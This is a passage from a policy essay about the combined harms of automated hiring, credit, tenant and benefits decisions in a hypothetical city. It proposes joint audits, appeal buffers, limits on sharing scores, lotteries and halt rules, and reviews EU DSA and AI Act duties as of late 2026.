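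Violence can be even harder to classify. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set fire to several of Waymo's driverless taxis. A count of attacks on AI products would include these fires, even though anger at AI was at most a small part of the reason for them.

Data centres have caused some of the most widespread opposition. The research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opponents in the United States had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and some have used their votes to oppose the projects.

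Opponents of a data centre have many of the advantages that the English students had. They live near one another, know where the building is, and often learn about it before construction starts. But they can often fight the project more easily through local votes, which don't count as unrest. A model based only on shared and visible harm would miss this and might predict unrest wherever a company plans a data centre. This suggests that a model of unrest should include whether people can get what they want by voting or going to court.

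Residents can rarely vote on a vendor's hiring software, so disputes about it tend to go to court. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him in more than 100 job applications, which Workday denies. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who can choose to join. Some will learn from the invitation that software may have rejected them.

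## Using the results to design tests and safeguards

Financial supervisors can't reliably predict crises, so they also try to make sure that banks can survive them. A city could likewise prepare for errors in automated decisions even if nobody can forecast a riot, because wrongly suspending someone's benefits harms them whether or not anyone protests.

### A joint audit in place of a stress test

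In a stress test, a supervisor applies the same hypothetical recession to every large bank and calculates which ones would run short of capital. The counterpart for AI is a joint audit, in which several automated systems judge the same sample of people.

A common test matters because firms tend to measure their own risks in incompatible ways. The largest online platforms in the EU must assess the risks they create. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. Readers therefore can't tell from such reports which platform has the bigger problem.

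An audit also has to check each step of hiring separately. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 percent of registrants and 49.8 percent of those hired. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study found five disparities between registration and hiring. The ratio of shortlisting rates between the sexes was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs, both below the four-fifths mark that US regulators use. According to the study, an audit under New York City's law on hiring software would have missed all five disparities. It also cites earlier research in which only 5 percent of 391 employers covered by that law had posted an audit.

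In the hypothetical city, an auditor could recruit 5,000 residents, including 1,000 from the minority, who agree to let their files be used. The hiring vendor, a bank, the tenant-report company and the benefits office would each run all 5,000 files through their systems without making real decisions. For each person and system, the auditor would record the result, the score and the data behind it.

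Suppose each system rejects 30 percent of the minority and 17.5 percent of everyone else, for an overall rate of 20 percent. The ratio of acceptance rates is 70/82.5, or 0.85, so every system passes the four-fifths test. If the systems decided independently, about 8 people would be rejected by all four based on the overall rate, or 12 based on each group's own rate. The auditor finds 60, of whom 36 belong to the minority. Minority residents are therefore six times as likely as others to be rejected by all four systems, even though each system passes the test.

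The overlap could still reflect real differences between people. An auditor who can rerun the systems, rather than only study past records, can check this by giving everyone the same credit score, moving the cut-offs so that each system still rejects 20 percent, and running the files again. If the count falls from 60 to 25, the shared score accounts for 35 of the 60. Bommasani and colleagues could rerun pymetrics's models because the same game results always produced the same recommendation. Language models can give different answers for the same file, so an auditor would have to run each file several times.

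The auditor can then simulate the stress by adding one missed loan payment to every file. If the tenant-report system rejects 30 percent of people instead of 20 percent, the missed payment causes ten extra rejections per 100 people. This measures only how the software reacts, not how many people end up without housing, since a rejected tenant may find a home elsewhere.

The auditor and the operators should agree beforehand on what result would trigger action. For example, they could agree to act if the people rejected by all four systems make up more than 0.5 percent of the sample and number more than three times what chance would produce within each group. The 60 people are 1.2 percent of the sample and five times the expected number, so the operators would have to correct or replace the credit score, offer a human review to residents whom several systems have rejected, and repeat the audit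 in six months.

Getting access is probably the hardest part. Pymetrics agreed not to edit, restrict or veto the research by Bommasani and colleagues, who signed non-disclosure agreements about company information. A city would need similar terms with every operator, and secure storage for files that combine people's debts, jobs and benefits. It should also draw a new sample for each test, because an operator who recognised the test files could treat them more generously.

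### Time and legal help as buffers

A city can reduce or delay the demands on residents' money by suspending debt recovery during an appeal, giving longer notice before a benefit stops and paying for legal help. It can't order them to save the way supervisors can order a bank to hold more capital.

In an earlier example, the benefits office wrongly demanded 600 from a worker who had 1,200 and owed 1,000 in rent. If the office waits for her appeal before collecting, she can pay the rent in full and avoid an eviction that might cost her 3,000. If the demand is valid and the appeal takes six months, the delay costs the office 15 at an interest rate of 5 percent. If one in twenty valid debts becomes impossible to collect in that time, the average cost rises by 30. At a total of 45 per case, waiting is worthwhile if it prevents one such eviction in every 67 cases. This estimate leaves out the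 cost of hearing the appeals, including those people make only to gain time.

The evidence for these buffers is indirect. Dutch parents got into much deeper trouble when officials refused them a payment plan, and Robodebt's refunds came years after the demands, but neither case shows how much a pause would have helped. Legal help reaches only people who realise they have something to appeal, so the notice should state that software was involved and which data it used.

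### Limits on passing flags and scores

Ring-fencing separates a bank's everyday deposits from its riskier business, so that losses in one part don't use up the money in the other. Britain has required it of its largest banks since 2019. A similar rule in the city could let the benefits office act on its own fraud flag but not send it to other agencies. A milder rule would let the office send the evidence behind the flag, with an expiry date.

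EU law already contains a narrow safeguard against carrying scores from one setting into another. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans social scoring, including scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission. Whether it covers an ordinary fraud flag depends on the case.

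Ring-fencing lets some real fraud go unnoticed, and a crude version would also block useful links, such as one that starts a payment when someone loses a job. The rule should therefore restrict accusations but not data about entitlements.

One objection to all such rules is that repairing each system would do more good than managing the links between them. We can test this with the linear model of the four-sector city, again with 5 points of direct harm in each sector. The table gives the total harm across the four sectors.

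| Spillover c | No safeguard | Halve the direct harm everywhere | Stop welfare harm from spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 22.5 |
| 0.15 | 36.4 | 18.2 | 29.6 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 100 | 53.8 |

Repairing the systems is better until c reaches about a quarter. Most known links from automated decisions to later harm are weak or unmeasured, so the objection seems right about what to do first, and a city with little data should start with repairs.

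Repairs may not be enough, though. In the joint audit, the minority still fared six times worse even though every system passed its own test. Repairing a system can also be difficult. Pymetrics tries to remove group disparities from every model it builds, yet some of its positions still failed the four-fifths test.

### Varied models and lotteries

Banking supervisors limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower. A city could similarly limit how many decisions depend on one vendor or score. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue for the broader goal of preventing any set of algorithms from severely limiting people's access to opportunity.

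Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks concerns the narrow places people must pass through to reach a job, a home or an education. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and strictly controls access to many opportunities. In one thought experiment, only warriors live well, and a test at age 16 selects them. Even if every child had the same training, those with a talent for writing or crafts would have no route to a good life. A severe bottleneck can therefore be unjust even if the test is accurate. By this standard, a credit score that decides loans, flats and jobs is worse than an equally accurate one that decides only loans.

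Buying from more vendors may not improve people's chances of being selected much, since someone rejected by one model would usually gain little from being assessed by another. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) compared ways of selecting patients that were equally useful to the decision-maker. Two selections drawn at random from all the equally useful ones treated a given patient the same way 69 to 80 percent of the time. When the selections came from models varied by common methods, such as retraining on shuffled data or using different features, they agreed 89 to 99 percent of the time.

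A lottery can add more variety. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's view that a person with a claim to something scarce is owed some chance of getting it, even if someone else's claim is slightly stronger. In their weighted lottery, each person's chance in a draw is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all remaining claims. If three people have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to one place, their chances are 45, 40 and 15 percent. They add that predictions are less certain than a ranking makes them look. In a widely used set of census data, 95 percent of people have recorded features that appear with both high and low incomes.

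A lender might accept a lottery only for applicants near the cut-off, where scores are least useful for predicting who will repay. Suppose 1,000 residents are in this range and four lenders can each accept 500 of them. If all four use the same ranking, they all reject the same 500 people. If each lender picks its 500 at random, only about 63 people are rejected by all four. However, if 92 percent of the higher-scoring half would repay and 90 percent of the lower-scoring half, each lender can expect five more defaults per 500 loans than with the ranking. A lottery would help less with jobs, because their number is fixed, and makes no sense for benefits, because everyone who qualifies is entitled to them.

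Several different models can be harder to audit than one. Ten models need ten sets of documents, and a fault that harms ten people is easier to miss than one that harms a hundred. A joint audit reduces this problem because the auditor can run the same sample through all ten. A lottery near the cut-off leaves only one model to inspect, which avoids most of the problem as long as the operator records every draw. Repairs are still harder with many vendors, because each has to find and fix its own faults, whereas one update can correct a shared model everywhere.

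### Halting a system

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 percent in a day. A city could likewise halt an AI system when complaints or successful appeals exceed a set rate. But complaints and appeals come only from people who know about a decision and dare to challenge it, so random checks of the system's decisions are more reliable.

Suppose staff review 100 randomly chosen suspensions a month and halt the system if at least 12 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5 percent, chance alone will trigger a halt about once every 20 years. If it is 20 percent, the first review has a 99 percent chance of triggering a halt. This check would almost certainly have stopped Michigan's automated fraud findings, 85 percent of which were wrong, within a month instead of about two years.

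Unlike an exchange, which can close for 15 minutes without much harm, a benefits office can't stop paying people, so the halt should apply only to suspensions, refusals and debt demands. The city has to pay for the reviews, accept that some fraud will go unchecked during a halt, and keep enough trained staff to take over. An agency that has already dismissed those staff will be tempted to ignore the alarm.

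### What EU law counts as systemic risk

Two EU laws already use the term "systemic risk". The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lists systemic risks that the largest online platforms and search engines must assess, but it doesn't define the term. The list includes illegal content, threats to elections and public security, and harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls these topics "broad and ambiguous".

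The AI Act defines systemic risk only for general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread to products built on those models. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Hacker and colleagues criticised both laws in 2025 for relying on "narrow or ambiguous" accounts of systemic risk, though they consider the DSA the better of the two. Their main complaint about the AI Act is that it requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to advanced models. Older models discriminate too, so on one reading discrimination can't be a systemic risk. They think the law is better read as requiring a significantly higher level of risk in advanced models, but even then a model could lose its systemic-risk status merely because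 newer ones had overtaken it. They also object to the market test, which they consider poorly suited to harms to people's dignity. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only in the code's more general lists.

Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because it keeps suitable workers from jobs and borrowers from credit. They would drop the market test and define systemic risk separately from deciding which companies have extra duties. This change would matter in the hypothetical city, where a small scoring model used by every landlord could be a serious common exposure even if training it took far fewer than 10^25 calculations.

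### Which duties apply in late 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include a yearly risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, an independent audit and access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The duties will now extend to ChatGPT's search function. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets January 2027 as the deadline for compliance.

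Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, test models and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its capacity is limited. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

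The rules that matter most for the city cover high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and access to public services. Providers of these systems will have to assess risks, check the quality of their data and keep records of the system's activity. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment in July postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

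Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessments until 15 January 2027. Each organisation will assess only its own use, so four offices could all file satisfactory assessments while rejecting the same people. But they must send the results to a supervisory authority, which could compare them to find shared vendors and decide where a joint audit is most urgent.

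### Safeguards that could suppress protest

A government that fears unrest could watch and silence the people it has harmed instead of helping them. The DSA lists public security among its systemic risks, so a cautious platform might remove calls for a lawful demonstration. An EU report quoted by Tech Policy Press warns that "over-moderation" by companies "may negatively affect civic discourse". Research on unrest could also aid repression, since a survey that asks suspended claimants whom they would contact about their case could give the police a list of likely organisers.

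One test of a safeguard is whether it would still be worth having if unrest were impossible. Suspending debt recovery during an appeal would pass, as would a joint audit, but predicting which districts will demonstrate would not. Errors and overlapping rejections should trigger action, while a protest should count only as a reason to look for a fault, since protests sometimes reveal one. An independent auditor should hold the survey answers, without names, and not share them with the benefits office or the police.

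The city should also judge the safeguards by how many wrong decisions they prevent, not by how rare demonstrations become.
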